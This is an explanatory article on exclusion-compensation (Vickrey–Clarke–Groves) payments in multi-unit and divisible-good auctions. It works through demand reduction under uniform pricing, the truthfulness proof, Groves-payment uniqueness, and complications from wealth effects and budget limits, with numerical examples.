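# Charging each bidder the loss it causes the others: exclusion-compensation payments in multi-unit and multi-seller auctions

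## What goes wrong when a good is split at a single price?

In auction theory, an exclusion-compensation payment is what a bidder pays to cover the value that the other bidders lose because it took part. It applies wherever a seller splits one supply among several buyers, as when a network operator shares out bandwidth or a treasury sells bonds. The idea goes back to William Vickrey's 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, which described a rule for selling a single item that gives bidders no reason to misstate what they would pay. Extending that rule to many units is difficult because the obvious extension, one common price for every unit, gives large buyers a reason to ask for less than they want.

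### Values, shares and strategies

A good is divisible if the seller can split its total quantity, Q, into shares of any size. *Auctioning Many Divisible Goods* (Ausubel and Cramton, 2004) includes electricity by the megawatt-hour and emissions by the ton among its examples. A bidder's value for z units, θ(z), is the most it would pay for them. Its marginal value, θ′(z), is what one more unit is worth to it when it already holds z. Marginal values usually fall as the holding grows, because a buyer puts the first units to their best use.

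Lazar and Semret (1998), in *Design, Analysis and Simulation of the Progressive Second Price Auction*, a paper on selling network bandwidth, use the standard measure of how well a bidder does. If it receives a units and pays c in total, its utility is value minus payment:

u = θ(a) − c.

An allocation is efficient if no other division of Q gives a higher total value, summed over everyone taking part. Payments cancel out of that sum because the seller receives whatever the buyers pay. When marginal values fall, the test for efficiency is that all bidders who get something have the same marginal value at the share they hold, and that no bidder who gets nothing values a first unit more highly than that. If two holders' marginal values differ, moving a little of the good from the holder with the lower value to the one with the higher value raises the total.

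The seller cannot see these values, so it has to ask for them, and each bidder will give whatever answer serves its own utility. A strategy is dominant if it is at least as good as any other whatever the rivals do. A set of bids is a Nash equilibrium if no bidder could do better by changing only its own bid. Where bidders do not know each other's values, the same definition applies to their rules for turning a value into a bid. Dominance is a much stronger property, because a bidder with a dominant strategy does not have to predict its rivals' behavior correctly, as it would in a Nash equilibrium.

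### The second-price rule for one item

In Vickrey's single-item auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. To prove this, let v be a bidder's value and r the highest bid among its rivals.

- If r is below v, a bid of v wins and leaves a gain of v − r. Any other winning bid leaves exactly the same gain, because the price is r either way. A bid below r throws the gain away.
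- If r is above v, a bid of v loses and leaves zero. The bidder could change that only by bidding above r, and it would then pay more than the item is worth to it.

Each bidder's bid determines whether it wins, but the winner pays a price set by a rival's bid. The item goes to whoever values it most, and, as Vickrey pointed out, bidders don't have to spend effort guessing what the others will do.

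The rule still works for several identical items if each bidder wants only one. The seller charges every winner the highest rejected bid, and bidding one's true value is still the best strategy because a winner's own bid never sets the price. Vickrey warned in the same article that this stops working when a bidder wants two items. That bidder's bid for the second item may set the price it pays for the first, so it is not equivalent to two separate bidders.

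### A hundred units at one price

Suppose a seller has 100 units and five firms have already bid. Each bid is a quantity and a unit price: (100, 1), (10, 2), (20, 4), (20, 7) and (30, 12). These numbers come from an example by Lazar and Semret, which uses a different payment rule. Assume each firm's price is its true value per unit. A sixth firm then arrives that values every unit at 10. The seller fills the highest-priced bids first until the units run out, and every winner pays the highest losing bid for each unit it gets.

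Only the rival at 12 values the good more than the sixth firm does. The efficient division therefore gives that rival its 30 units and the sixth firm the other 70, for a total value of 360 + 700 = 1,060. The sixth firm can have its 70 units by asking for them at a price of 10, but it does better by asking for fewer:

| Units requested | Highest losing bid | Payment | Value | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
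| 20 | 1 | 20 | 200 | 180 |
| 30 | 2 | 60 | 300 | 240 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 500 | 300 |
| 70 | 7 | 490 | 700 | 210 |

Asking for all 100 units would be worse for the sixth firm than any of these. The firm would still win 70, but its own bid of 10 for the other 30 would be the highest losing bid, so its utility would be zero.

So the firm asks for 50 units. The 20 more it gives up are worth 200 to it and would cost only 140 at a price of 7. But buying them would also raise the price of the other 50 from 4 to 7, which adds 150 to the bill and brings the cost of the last 20 units to 290.

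Those units go to the rival that values them at 7, and total value falls by 60, to 1,000. The seller's revenue falls by much more, from 700 to 400. Of that 300, 60 is the lost total value and 240 goes to the buyers: 90 to the sixth firm, 90 to the rival at 12 (which did nothing to bring this about) and 60 to the rival at 7.

Economists call this demand reduction. A bidder asks for fewer units than it wants in order to lower the price of the units it gets. This does not depend on which bid sets the price. Theory papers mostly use the highest losing bid, while electricity and Treasury markets often use the lowest winning bid, as *Uniform price auction with quantity constraints* (2024) notes. If the lowest winning bid set the price, the sixth firm would bid for 50 units at slightly above 4, and its outcome would be almost exactly the same.

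### How general the problem is

Real bidders cannot see everyone else's bids, as the sixth firm could, but they still face the same temptation. Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014), in *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions*, work through a case with two bidders and two units. A bidder values the two units equally, at v each. Only that bidder knows its v, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Each submits one bid per unit, the two highest bids win, and the price is the third-highest bid. In one equilibrium, each bidder bids v for a first unit and zero for a second.

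To see why that holds together, let a bidder raise its second bid from b to b + ε, for some small ε. With probability ε/100 the rival's first bid lies in the gap, and the bidder wins an extra unit worth v − b to it after payment. With probability (100 − b)/100 the rival's first bid lies higher still. The bidder then wins one unit, as it would have anyway, and pays ε more for it. The net effect is

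ε(v − b)/100 − ε(100 − b)/100 = −ε(100 − v)/100,

which is a loss for every v below 100. Each bidder therefore takes one unit, the price is zero, and the seller earns nothing. The expected total value is 100, when giving both units to the keener bidder would have produced 133.

This game also has an honest, efficient equilibrium, but it disappears if the second unit is worth even slightly less than the first. Bidding zero on the second unit is then the only equilibrium in which both bidders follow the same rule and never bid less when their values are higher.

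The general theorem in Ausubel and colleagues shows how narrow the exceptions are. If each bidder has a constant value per unit up to some capacity, and the values are drawn independently, the uniform-price auction has an efficient equilibrium only if all the capacities are equal and divide the supply exactly. Suppose each bidder can use a quarter of the good. The four highest bidders get all they can use, and the fifth bidder's bid sets the price. The fifth wins nothing, so it gains nothing from a lower price. If each bidder can instead use three tenths, the top three get all they can use, the fourth gets the remaining tenth, and the fourth's bid for the amount it didn't win sets the price it pays. The fourth therefore has a reason to bid below its value, and since any bidder might turn out to be the fourth, all of them bid below their values.

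Shading misallocates units when some bidders shade more than others. A price rise costs a bidder more when it is buying more units, so large bidders shade more than small ones and lose units to rivals that value them less. If everyone shaded equally, the highest bids would still come from the bidders with the highest values.

More competition weakens the effect. Ausubel and colleagues also solve a case with n identical bidders, each with marginal value v − ρq for its q-th unit, where ρ measures how fast the value falls. In the equilibrium they study, each bidder offers

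v − ((n − 1)/(n − 2)) ρq.

With three bidders, the offers fall twice as fast as the true values. With ten, they fall only an eighth faster, and the gap closes as the number of bidders grows. Because these bidders are identical, the good is still divided efficiently, and only the seller loses. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (2026) proves that if each bidder names one price for all its units and never overbids, the best possible division is worth at most 2.188 times what an equilibrium delivers, when each bidder's value is counted only up to its budget. An equilibrium therefore delivers at least about 46 percent of the best possible value, a guarantee that still allows more than half to be lost.

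### Why sellers use it anyway

For decades, prominent economists believed that a single price would make honest bidding safe. Milton Friedman proposed single-price auctions for US government debt in 1960. The idea returned after the 1991 scandal over Salomon Brothers' conduct in Treasury auctions, when Merton Miller told the *New York Times* that under such a rule "You just bid what you think it's worth." An earlier draft of *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel and Cramton, 1998) called this the "uniform-price auction fallacy" because it applies the logic of the one-item auction to buyers who want many units. The Treasury adopted single-price auctions for all its marketable securities in November 1998.

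The choice may still have been reasonable, because a single price is easy to explain and spares small bidders from guessing where the market will clear. Ausubel and colleagues report that the share going to the five largest buyers fell by ten percentage points in the Treasury's trial of uniform pricing. They think this effect could be a decisive argument for uniform pricing in some markets, since large bidders that hold back leave room for smaller ones.

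Holding back can also look much like collusion. *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects* (Ausubel, 2004) describes a German auction in October 1999 that sold ten nearly identical blocks of mobile-phone spectrum in rounds of rising bids. Mannesmann opened at 36.36 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 40 million on the other five. The minimum raise was ten percent, which would bring the cheaper five to almost exactly 40 million. T-Mobil bid 40.01 million on those five and did not bid on the others. Nobody bid again, so the two largest operators split the market at what seems to have been an uncompetitive price. The theorem does not strictly cover this auction because the bids were not sealed, but the incentive is the same. Bidders in laboratory experiments hold back too.

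The main alternative in use is pay-as-bid pricing, in which each winner pays its own bids. It was the most common format in a survey of 48 countries' debt auctions cited by Ausubel and colleagues. Of these countries, 24 used only pay-as-bid pricing and 9 used only a uniform price. *How competitive are pay-as-bid auction games?* (2025) finds that electricity balancing markets often use pay-as-bid pricing, while day-ahead markets usually use a uniform price.

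Under pay-as-bid, lowering the bid on a later unit saves nothing on the earlier ones, which removes that incentive for demand reduction. If bidders have constant values up to equal capacities and draw those values from the same distribution, they can all shade their bids alike, and the outcome can be efficient. This no longer holds when bidders differ. A winner who bids its full value also gains nothing, so bidders have no reason to bid honestly. Against the five rivals above, the sixth firm's best pay-as-bid offer is again 50 units at just over 4, and the same 60 of value is lost. Neither format is always better than the other on efficiency or on revenue.

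Some rules for dividing a resource charge everyone the same unit price and are still fully efficient in equilibrium. Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026) construct such rules in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* by changing how bids turn into shares, so that the good no longer simply goes to the highest bids in order. But efficiency in equilibrium is a weaker guarantee than that of the second-price auction, where a bidder can be honest without knowing anything about its rivals.

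Ausubel traces that stronger guarantee to Vickrey's principle that what a winner pays should depend as little as possible on its own bids. A uniform price violates this principle whenever a large buyer's request changes the price of everything else it is buying. Following the principle here would require a payment rule that lets the sixth firm ask for all 70 units without making the first 50 more expensive.

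## How is each bidder's payment calculated?

The seller can keep the price of the first 50 units unchanged if it prices each unit separately, charging what that unit was worth to the rival who would otherwise have received it. The sum of those prices is the exclusion-compensation payment. The seller can calculate it by dividing the units again without the bidder, by adding up losing bids, or by measuring an area under a curve. The three methods give the same number as long as marginal values fall.

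### Dividing the good again without the bidder

Suppose each bidder submits a full demand schedule, reporting its marginal value at every quantity. The seller finds the division with the highest total value according to those reports. Then it takes one winner, strikes out that winner's bids, and divides the whole supply again among the rest. The winner pays

c = (the others' total value without it) − (the others' total value with it).

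The seller repeats this calculation for every winner. Neither term includes the bidder's own value. Economists call the combination of the highest-value division and this charge the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism.

Take a sale of four identical units to three bidders with these marginal values:

| Bidder | First unit | Second unit | Third unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 3 |
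| C | 7 | 4 | 2 |

The four highest values are 10, 9, 8 and 7, so A wins two units and B and C win one each. If A had stayed away, B and C would have taken two units each. The payments are:

| Bidder | Units won | Others' value without it | Others' value with it | Payment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 + 7 + 6 + 4 = 26 | 9 + 7 = 16 | 10 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 10 + 8 + 7 + 5 = 30 | 10 + 8 + 7 = 25 | 5 | 4 |
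| C | 1 | 10 + 9 + 8 + 6 = 33 | 10 + 9 + 8 = 27 | 6 | 1 |

### Adding up the losing bids

Most of the numbers in each row cancel. A's rivals get the units they value at 9 and 7 whether or not A takes part, which leaves a payment of 6 + 4. The same cancellation occurs whenever marginal values fall. Removing a bidder that won k units frees those units for the k highest losing bids made by others, so the bidder pays the sum of those bids. Ausubel assigns these prices unit by unit, starting with the lowest, so A pays 4 for its first unit and 6 for its second.

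A bidder's own losing bids don't count toward its payment. The highest losing bid in this sale is B's offer of 6 for a second unit, which would set B's price in a uniform-price auction. Here B pays 5, which is A's losing bid, and lowering its second offer would not reduce that payment. C pays 6 because B's offer does count against C. When only one unit is for sale, k is 1 and the winner pays the second-highest bid, as in Vickrey's single-item auction.

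This shortcut fails if some bidder's marginal values rise. Suppose two units are for sale. X would pay 8 for one, Y would pay 3 for one, and Z would pay 10 for the pair but nothing for a single unit. X and Y win because their combined value, 11, exceeds Z's 10. There are no losing bids for single units to add up, but the seller can still calculate the payments by finding the best allocation without each winner. Without X, the best allocation gives both units to Z, for a value of 10. With X, the other bidders get a total value of 3, so X pays the difference, 7. By the same calculation, Y pays 10 − 8 = 2.

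### The area under a staircase

When the good is divisible, the list of losing bids becomes a curve. Let D(y) be the total quantity that a bidder's rivals want at unit prices above y. At a price of y, the bidder can have whatever those rivals leave over:

R(y) = Q − D(y), or zero if D(y) is more than Q.

The residual price schedule turns this around. P(z) is the lowest price y at which R(y) is at least z, or in other words the price at which the bidder can take its z-th unit from its rivals. A bidder that wins a quantity a pays the area under the schedule up to that point:

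c = ∫₀ᵃ P(z) dz.

This area equals the value the other bidders lose when the bidder takes part, because each thin slice of the good that the bidder takes at height P(z) would otherwise have gone to a rival who valued it at P(z).

In the 100-unit example, the sixth firm faced bids of (100, 1), (10, 2), (20, 4), (20, 7) and (30, 12). Without the sixth firm, the rival at 1 would have received only the last 20 units. Those are the cheapest units for the sixth firm to take, and the schedule climbs from there:

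| Units taken | Price per unit | Cost of this step | Total payment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 180 |
| Next 10 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 260 |
| Next 20 | 4 | 80 | 120 | 380 |
| Next 20 | 7 | 140 | 260 | 440 |
| Last 30 | 12 | 360 | 620 | 380 |

The sixth firm values each unit at 10, so it does best with 70 units. It pays 260 for units worth 700 to it, a gain of 440. Comparing how the good would be divided with and without the sixth firm gives the same charge. The other five firms would get a total value of 620 without it and get 360 with it, a loss of 260. All of the 360 goes to the rival that values each unit at 12.

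Going from 50 units to 70 now costs the sixth firm 140, instead of the 290 it would cost at a single price. Lazar and Semret compare the charge to a progressive income tax, where the higher rate applies only to the income inside the higher bracket.

When the bidders' demand curves are smooth, the schedule starts at the price that would clear the market without the bidder and rises to the price that clears the market with it, as Ausubel shows in a diagram. The bidder's average price therefore lies between the two. Vickrey explained the payments in terms of sellers, with each supplier getting what a perfectly discriminating monopolist could extract from the demand its competitors leave unserved. Similarly, a buyer pays as if it bought units one at a time from its rivals, paying for each only what its current holder thinks it is worth.

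Once a bidder's quantity is fixed, its payment depends only on the rivals' bids, which is why reporting its true schedule is a dominant strategy.

### Different winners pay different prices

Two bidders can buy the same amount in the same auction and pay different prices, as B and C do in the four-unit sale. The gap can be much wider, as in the 100-unit example, where the sixth firm pays an average of about 3.71 per unit. If that firm reported a value of 10 for each of the 100 units, the rival at 12 pays 10 per unit, or 300 for its 30 units, because the sixth firm would otherwise have bought those units too.

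Vickrey objected to his own scheme on the ground that it favored large traders, who would buy at lower average prices than their smaller competitors. A simple case shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose n bidders have marginal values of v − ρq, where v differs between bidders but ρ does not, and all of them win something at a clearing price of p. Taking one more unit from the n − 1 rivals raises their marginal values by ρ/(n − 1). A bidder's residual price schedule is therefore a straight line that climbs at this rate and reaches p at the quantity the bidder wins, a. Its average price is the height of the line at the halfway point:

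p − ρa / (2(n − 1)).

With three bidders, ρ = 1 and a clearing price of 20, a bidder that wins 12 units pays 17 per unit, while one that wins 4 pays 19. This discount for larger buyers shrinks as the number of bidders grows, and it doesn't occur in every auction. In the four-unit sale, A and B both pay an average of 5 per unit, although A buys twice as much.

Vickrey saw that firms would also have a reason to merge. If B and C merged, the new firm would still win two units, but A, the only rival left, wants just one more. The merged firm would pay 5 in total, instead of the 11 that B and C paid between them.

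### Paying nothing, and reserve prices

A bidder pays nothing if it displaces no other bidder. If the sixth firm's only rival were the one asking for 30 units at 12, the sixth firm would pay nothing for the other 70 units, however much it valued them.

A seller can prevent this with a reserve price, the lowest unit price it will accept. The reserve works like a bid by the seller for the whole quantity, so the calculation needs no new rule. It raises any part of the staircase below the reserve to that price. With a reserve of 3 in the 100-unit example, the first 30 units cost 3 each instead of 1 or 2, and the sixth firm pays 90 + 80 + 140 = 310. The charge now includes the value to the seller of units the seller would otherwise have kept.

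*The Effects of Latency on a Progressive Second-Price Auction* (Blazek, Olson and Harris, 2025) uses a simulation that shows how much a reserve can matter. In it, 100 buyers competed for 1,000 units in the progressive second-price (PSP) auction, where a bid is only one quantity and one price. The buyers kept revising their bids, and at intervals each cut its request to halfway between what it had asked for and what it had received. In the end, no buyer could improve on its bid by more than a small amount, and each received exactly what it asked for. Removing any one buyer would not have given the others more, because their requests were already filled, so every payment was zero. Together the buyers could have used at least 5,000 units, but the final bids did not reflect any of that unmet demand.

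| Reserve price | Total value to buyers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,545 | 0 |
| 6 | 15,545 | 6,000 |
| 12 | 15,537 | 12,000 |
| 14 | 12,623 | 11,021 |
| 16 | 5,785 | 5,344 |

Reserve prices up to 12 moved money from the buyers to the seller and barely changed how the units were allocated. The buyers displaced only the seller, so they paid the reserve price for each of the 1,000 units. A reserve of 14 exceeded some buyers' marginal values at the shares they would have held, so the seller kept about a fifth of the supply. At 16 it kept about two thirds. These equilibria come from a bidding procedure that Blazek and colleagues designed to drive payments down, so they show how low revenue can go. Other equilibria of the same auction bring in far more.

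### Where the idea and its name came from

Vickrey described the payment in his 1961 paper, before turning to the single-item auction. He imagined a public agency that buys all of a commodity from its producers and sells it to its users. The agency would pay each producer, for its r-th unit, the price that would have cleared the market if that producer had supplied only r units. It would charge each buyer by the same rule, applied to units bought. The agency would lose money, because it would pay producers more than the competitive price on average and charge buyers less. Vickrey thought this made the scheme far too expensive and saw little chance that anyone would use it. A seller with a fixed supply has no producers to pay, so it gives up revenue instead. Ausubel and Milgrom write in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that economists largely ignored Vickrey's discovery for a decade.

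In *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, Clarke (1971) arrived at a similar schedule from a different problem, which was how much a group should buy of something all its members share when each member gains by understating its value to them. He set each member's price for an extra unit at the unit's cost minus the total value the other members report for it. If another streetlight costs 100 and the other residents report a total value of 70, the remaining resident's price for it is 30.

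In Clarke's scheme, part of each member's bill is fixed, based on a share of the cost assigned in advance. The rest is an area under the member's price schedule, measured from the output the group would choose if the assigned share replaced the member's report to the output it actually chooses. The group always collects at least the cost. Clarke estimated that any surplus would be tiny except in very small groups. For more than ten members, with assigned prices off by ten percent on average, he put it at no more than 0.05 percent of the cost.

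In *Incentives in Teams*, Theodore Groves (1973) describes a large firm whose head divides a scarce resource among divisions. The division managers know more about their own operations than the head does, and a manager who cares only about their own division's profit may gain by sending the head false information. Groves proposes adding to each division's profit the expected profits of all the other divisions, minus a constant. Each manager's total then rises and falls with the profit of the whole firm.

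Replacing the constant with the total value the others could have reached without this division gives the auction payment. The division cannot influence that amount either, so its incentives stay the same, and its net charge is the others' value without it minus their value with it. Groves interpreted the charges as prices for the resource and noted that they would generally differ between divisions. When the divisions are identical apart from chance differences in their circumstances, the price per unit falls in a straight line as the allocation grows, as it does for the bidders with equally steep demand above. His reference list includes neither Vickrey nor Clarke.

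Later writers saw these as versions of one idea. *Incentive-based Decentralization* describes the guiding principle as charging each person for the loss their choice causes everyone else. In a yes-or-no public decision, anyone whose vote changes the result therefore pays the net value the others placed on the opposite result.

The phrase "exclusion-compensation principle" appears in Lazar and Semret's 1998 paper. They write the payment as a sum over the rivals, multiplying each rival's bid price by the quantity it loses:

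c = Σ pⱼ × (j's share without the bidder − j's share with it).

They describe this as the "social opportunity cost" of the bidder's allocation, as measured by the bids of the users it excludes.

Despite the name, the excluded bidders receive no compensation. In the 100-unit example, the rival at 7 loses 20 units that it valued at 140, but all 260 goes to the seller. Lazar and Semret say that the payment compensates the seller for the most revenue it could have lost, and 260 is the most that the displaced bidders had offered for those 70 units. Giving the money to the displaced bidders would give them a reason to exaggerate their bids. If the rival at 7 expected to lose its 20 units to the sixth firm and be paid its own bid for them, it could bid 9 and collect 180.

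The term is still in use and still confusing. Blazek and Harris (2025), in *Bipartiteness in Progressive Second-Price Multi-Auction Networks with Perfect Substitute*, give the same integral and call it the exclusion-compensation payment "to buyer i", but they subtract it from that buyer's utility as a cost.

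## Why is honesty the best strategy when bidders report their whole demand?

Reporting one's true schedule is a dominant strategy because the exclusion-compensation payment makes every bidder want the same division the seller is trying to find. The proof is short, but it relies on assumptions about money, information and computing. If any of them fails, a bidder can sometimes do better by misreporting.

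### The proof

Take one bidder and write θ(a) for its true value for the share a that it receives. Let W be the total value the others would have reached without it, and O the total value they reach with it, both according to their bids. The bidder pays W − O, so its utility is

u = θ(a) − (W − O) = [θ(a) + O] − W.

The seller calculates W without this bidder's bids, so nothing the bidder reports can change it. The bidder therefore wants the bracket to be as large as possible. The bracket is the total value of the division, counting the bidder's own share at its true value and everyone else's shares at their reported values.

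The seller picks the division with the highest reported total. If the bidder reports its true schedule, the reported total equals the bracket for every possible division, so the seller picks the division the bidder would pick for itself. A false report makes the seller maximize some other number, which may leave the bidder just as well off but can't leave it better off.

The sixth firm in the 100-unit example values every unit at 10, and its rivals would reach a total value of 620 without it. Here is what happens if it reports 6 or 13 per unit instead of 10:

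| Reported value per unit | Units won | True value to the firm | Others' value | Total | Utility (total − 620) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 380 |
| 10 (true) | 70 | 700 | 360 | 1,060 | 440 |
| 13 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 380 |

If the firm reports 6, then 20 units that it values at 10 each go to the rival that values them at 7, and total value falls by 60. If it reports 13, it takes 30 units from the rival that values them at 12, and total value again falls by 60. In both cases, the firm's own utility falls by the full 60.

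Some false reports don't reduce the firm's profit, because any report between 7 and 12 wins the same 70 units for the same payment. But the firm would have to know its rivals' bids to know which ones are harmless. If the rival that bid 12 had bid 10.5 instead, the firm would have won that rival's 30 units at 10.5 each by reporting 11, and lost 15 on them.

The proof holds whether or not the rivals are honest, because O and W are calculated from their bids, whatever their true values. If the rival that bid 12 really valued its units at 5, the sixth firm would still do best by reporting 10. The division would no longer be efficient, though, since the seller can only maximize the total that bidders report. An honest bidder also never ends up worse off than if it had stayed away. The seller could have given it nothing and left the others with W, so the bracket is at least W. The proof considers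 only one bidder at a time, however, and several bidders who change their bids together can still gain.

With identical units, the same conclusion can be shown one unit at a time. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) writes a bidder's payoff as a sum of separate second-price payoffs, one for each unit. Suppose a bidder raises its bid by one step, from b to b + 1, for a unit it values at θ. Its payoff changes by θ − b if the unit's price is exactly b, and otherwise stays the same. In the four-unit sale, bidder A faces prices of 4, 6, 7 and 9 for successive units, and its third unit is worth 5. Raising the third bid from 5 to 7 makes no difference, but raising it from 7 to 8 wins the unit at a loss of 2. The only link between the units is that bids may not rise from one unit to the next. The paper proves that a bidder whose bids are untruthful can always take an improving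 step toward the truth without breaking that rule.

The proof holds even when marginal values don't fall, unlike the losing-bids shortcut. In the earlier two-unit sale, Z bids 10 for the pair and loses to X and Y, who bid 8 and 3 for one unit each. To win, Z would have to report more than 11, and it would then pay 11 for a pair it values at 10.

If the seller used the shortcut anyway, it would charge X and Y nothing, so X would have a reason to exaggerate. If a unit were really worth only 2 to X, an honest bid would lose, since 2 + 3 is less than 10, but a bid of 8 would win the unit for free.

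### Could a different payment work as well?

In Groves's family of payments, each bidder pays H − O, where H is any amount that doesn't depend on its own report. The proof works for every choice of H. For example, adding a flat fee of 50 to each bill leaves honesty dominant for anyone who still wants to take part. Laffont and Green (1977) proved in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* that if an efficient rule makes honesty a dominant strategy, its payments belong to this family.

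Their proof needs a very large set of possible valuations, such as all continuous ones. A seller of bandwidth may know enough to narrow that set, for instance that marginal values fall. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that narrowing the set usually doesn't widen the choice of payment rules. His theorem covers any set of valuations that is "smoothly connected", meaning that any valuation in the set can change gradually into any other without leaving the set. Every convex set qualifies. Since a weighted average of two schedules with falling marginal values also has falling marginal values, the theorem applies to the usual model of a divisible good, even if the seller knows that every marginal value falls in a straight line.

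Holmström's proof shows that if honesty is to remain the best strategy, any extra charge the seller adds can't depend on the bidder's own report. Total value is at its peak when the bidder is honest, so a very small lie lowers it by almost nothing, even relative to the size of the lie. If the extra charge had any slope at that point, the bidder could gain by shading its report slightly in the direction that lowers the charge. The charge must therefore be flat at every truthful report. Any two valuations lie on a smooth path, and a charge that is flat all along the path is the same at both ends.

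If bidders can refuse to take part and the seller never pays them, only the exclusion-compensation payment remains. Suppose a bidder might turn out to have no use for the good. If it reports this, the others get a total value of W, and the bidder pays H − W. The bidder would refuse to take part if this amount were positive, and the seller would be paying the bidder if it were negative, so H must equal W.

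The theorem can fail if the possible values have gaps. Suppose a seller has one item, everyone knows that one bidder's value is either 4 or 10, and a rival has bid 6. Any price from 4 to 10 keeps the first bidder honest, because it will pay the price if its value is 10 and gains nothing by claiming 10 if its value is 4. The exclusion-compensation payment is 6, but the seller could charge nearly 10 and still sell efficiently. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) derives the efficient rule that earns the most when values have gaps, using payments more general than Groves's.

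Holmström shows by example that a kink in how valuations vary can have a similar effect. *On the uniqueness of Groves mechanisms and the payoff equivalence principle* gives a weaker condition that allows some kinks and is necessary and sufficient for uniqueness.

Holmström considered his theorem bad news, because Groves payments generally don't add up to zero. A group dividing something it already owns would have to give any surplus to an outsider or find money to cover any deficit. This is less of a problem for an auctioneer, who keeps whatever the bidders pay.

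### When spending changes what money is worth

The proof subtracts the payment from the value, which makes sense only if an extra dollar matters equally to a bidder however much it has already spent. Economists call this condition quasilinear utility.

Consider a bidder with 49 in cash. Its satisfaction is 5 from a first unit, 4 more from a second, plus the square root of the money it has left. What it would pay for the second unit depends on what the first one cost:

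| Price of first unit | Money left | Most it would pay for a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 40 |
| 13 | 36 | 32 |
| 24 | 25 | 24 |

In the middle row, the bidder has 36 left, which contributes 6 to its satisfaction. It can spend at most 32 more on the second unit, because with only 4 left, the satisfaction it loses (6 − 2 = 4) equals the satisfaction it gets from the unit.

If a demand schedule states how many units the bidder would buy when they all cost the same, the honest schedule puts the second unit at 24. But under the exclusion-compensation payment, early units usually cost less than later ones, so the bidder has more money left for the second unit than it would if both cost the same. It should therefore bid above 24, but how far above depends on its rivals' bids, so no single report is best against all of them.

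Baisa (2015), in *Overbidding and Inefficiencies in Multi-unit Vickrey Auctions for Normal Goods*, finds that for any good that people want more of as they get richer, bidders report their demand for the first unit honestly but tend to overstate their demand for later ones. In uniform-price auctions, large buyers do the opposite and understate their demand.

Baisa (2020), in *Efficient multiunit auctions for normal goods*, shows that a different payment rule can make honesty the best strategy again for two bidders if a single number describes each bidder's preferences. He also proves that when describing those preferences takes several numbers, no rule can keep all the Vickrey auction's good properties without the seller running a deficit.

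The difficulty arises when a bidder buys several units, because buying one can change how much it is willing to pay for the next. This can't happen to a bidder who wants only one unit, so honesty can remain a dominant strategy. *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences* (2026) proves that, for such bidders, charging the lowest prices at which supply meets demand is the only rule that makes honesty dominant while also selling everything, paying no subsidies, treating identical bidders equally and never leaving anyone worse off for taking part.

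### When bidders have budgets

A budget is an extreme case of the same problem, because the bidder can't spend anything beyond it. Suppose the sixth firm can spend at most 120. If it honestly reports a value of 10 for all 100 units, it wins 70 of them and owes 260, which it can't pay. It would prefer to win only 50 units, which cost exactly 120, but to do that it has to understate its demand, and it can't know by how much without seeing the other bids.

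A seller that asks for budgets as well as values needs a goal other than maximizing total value. As *Polyhedral Clinching Auctions and the Adwords Polytope* (2012) notes, no auction with budgets can always maximize total value while keeping bidders honest and never charging them more than their value. It would have to give the good almost for free to a bidder with a high value and almost no money, and others would then pretend to be that bidder. Economists therefore aim for Pareto optimality, meaning that no change to the shares and payments could make someone better off without hurting anyone else, including the seller.

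In *Multi-unit auctions with budget limits*, Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan (2012) consider bidders who each have a constant value per unit and a private, fixed limit on what they can pay. They prove that no deterministic auction for such bidders can always be Pareto optimal while also making honesty a dominant strategy, paying out no more than it collects, and never charging a bidder more than its value or its budget.

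The proof starts from the easier case in which the seller already knows the budgets. An adapted version of Ausubel's clinching auction then has all the properties. The price rises gradually, and a bidder secures units at the current price whenever its rivals can no longer afford all the remaining units. Dobzinski and colleagues show that, for two bidders and almost any pair of budgets, every auction with these properties gives the same result as this one. An auction that works for private budgets would also have to work for known ones, so it would have to give the same result as the clinching auction, in which a bidder can gain by exaggerating its budget.

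Suppose two units are for sale to two bidders who value each unit at 200. The first bidder has a budget of 100 and the second has a budget of 140.

- If both are honest, the first bidder can afford only one unit once the price passes 50. The second bidder therefore secures a unit at 50 and has 90 left. The price then climbs to 90, where the second bidder runs out of money, and the first bidder buys the other unit for 90.
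- If the first bidder claims a budget of 110, it appears able to afford two units until the price reaches 55. The second bidder pays 55 for its unit and has only 85 left, so the first bidder gets the other unit for 85.

The lie saves the first bidder 5 by draining its rival's budget. Without budget limits, the lie wouldn't work, because the price a rival pays for one unit wouldn't affect its bid for the next.

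When the seller does know the budgets, the result can be quite different from that of an ordinary Vickrey auction. Dobzinski and colleagues consider one divisible good and two bidders who each have a budget of 1. Suppose one bidder values the whole good at 2 and the other values it more highly. The higher-value bidder gets five eighths and spends its whole budget, while the other gets three eighths and pays 0.5. Giving everything to the higher-value bidder would create more value, but that bidder has no money left to pay for the other's share.

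The auction can also raise a reasonable amount of money. With m units and n bidders, it earns at least

(m / (m + n)) × (1 − β)

of what a monopolist who knew every value and budget could earn at a single price, where β is the largest share of the units that the monopolist would sell to one buyer. For 1,000 units, ten bidders and a largest share of 20 percent, that is at least 79 percent.

These positive results depend on constant values per unit. *On Multiple Round Sponsored Search Auctions with Budgets* (2011) shows that if marginal values are private and decreasing, the impossibility result holds again, even with two units and known budgets. A bidder can then misstate its marginal values to make its rivals pay more, which leaves them less money to bid against it.

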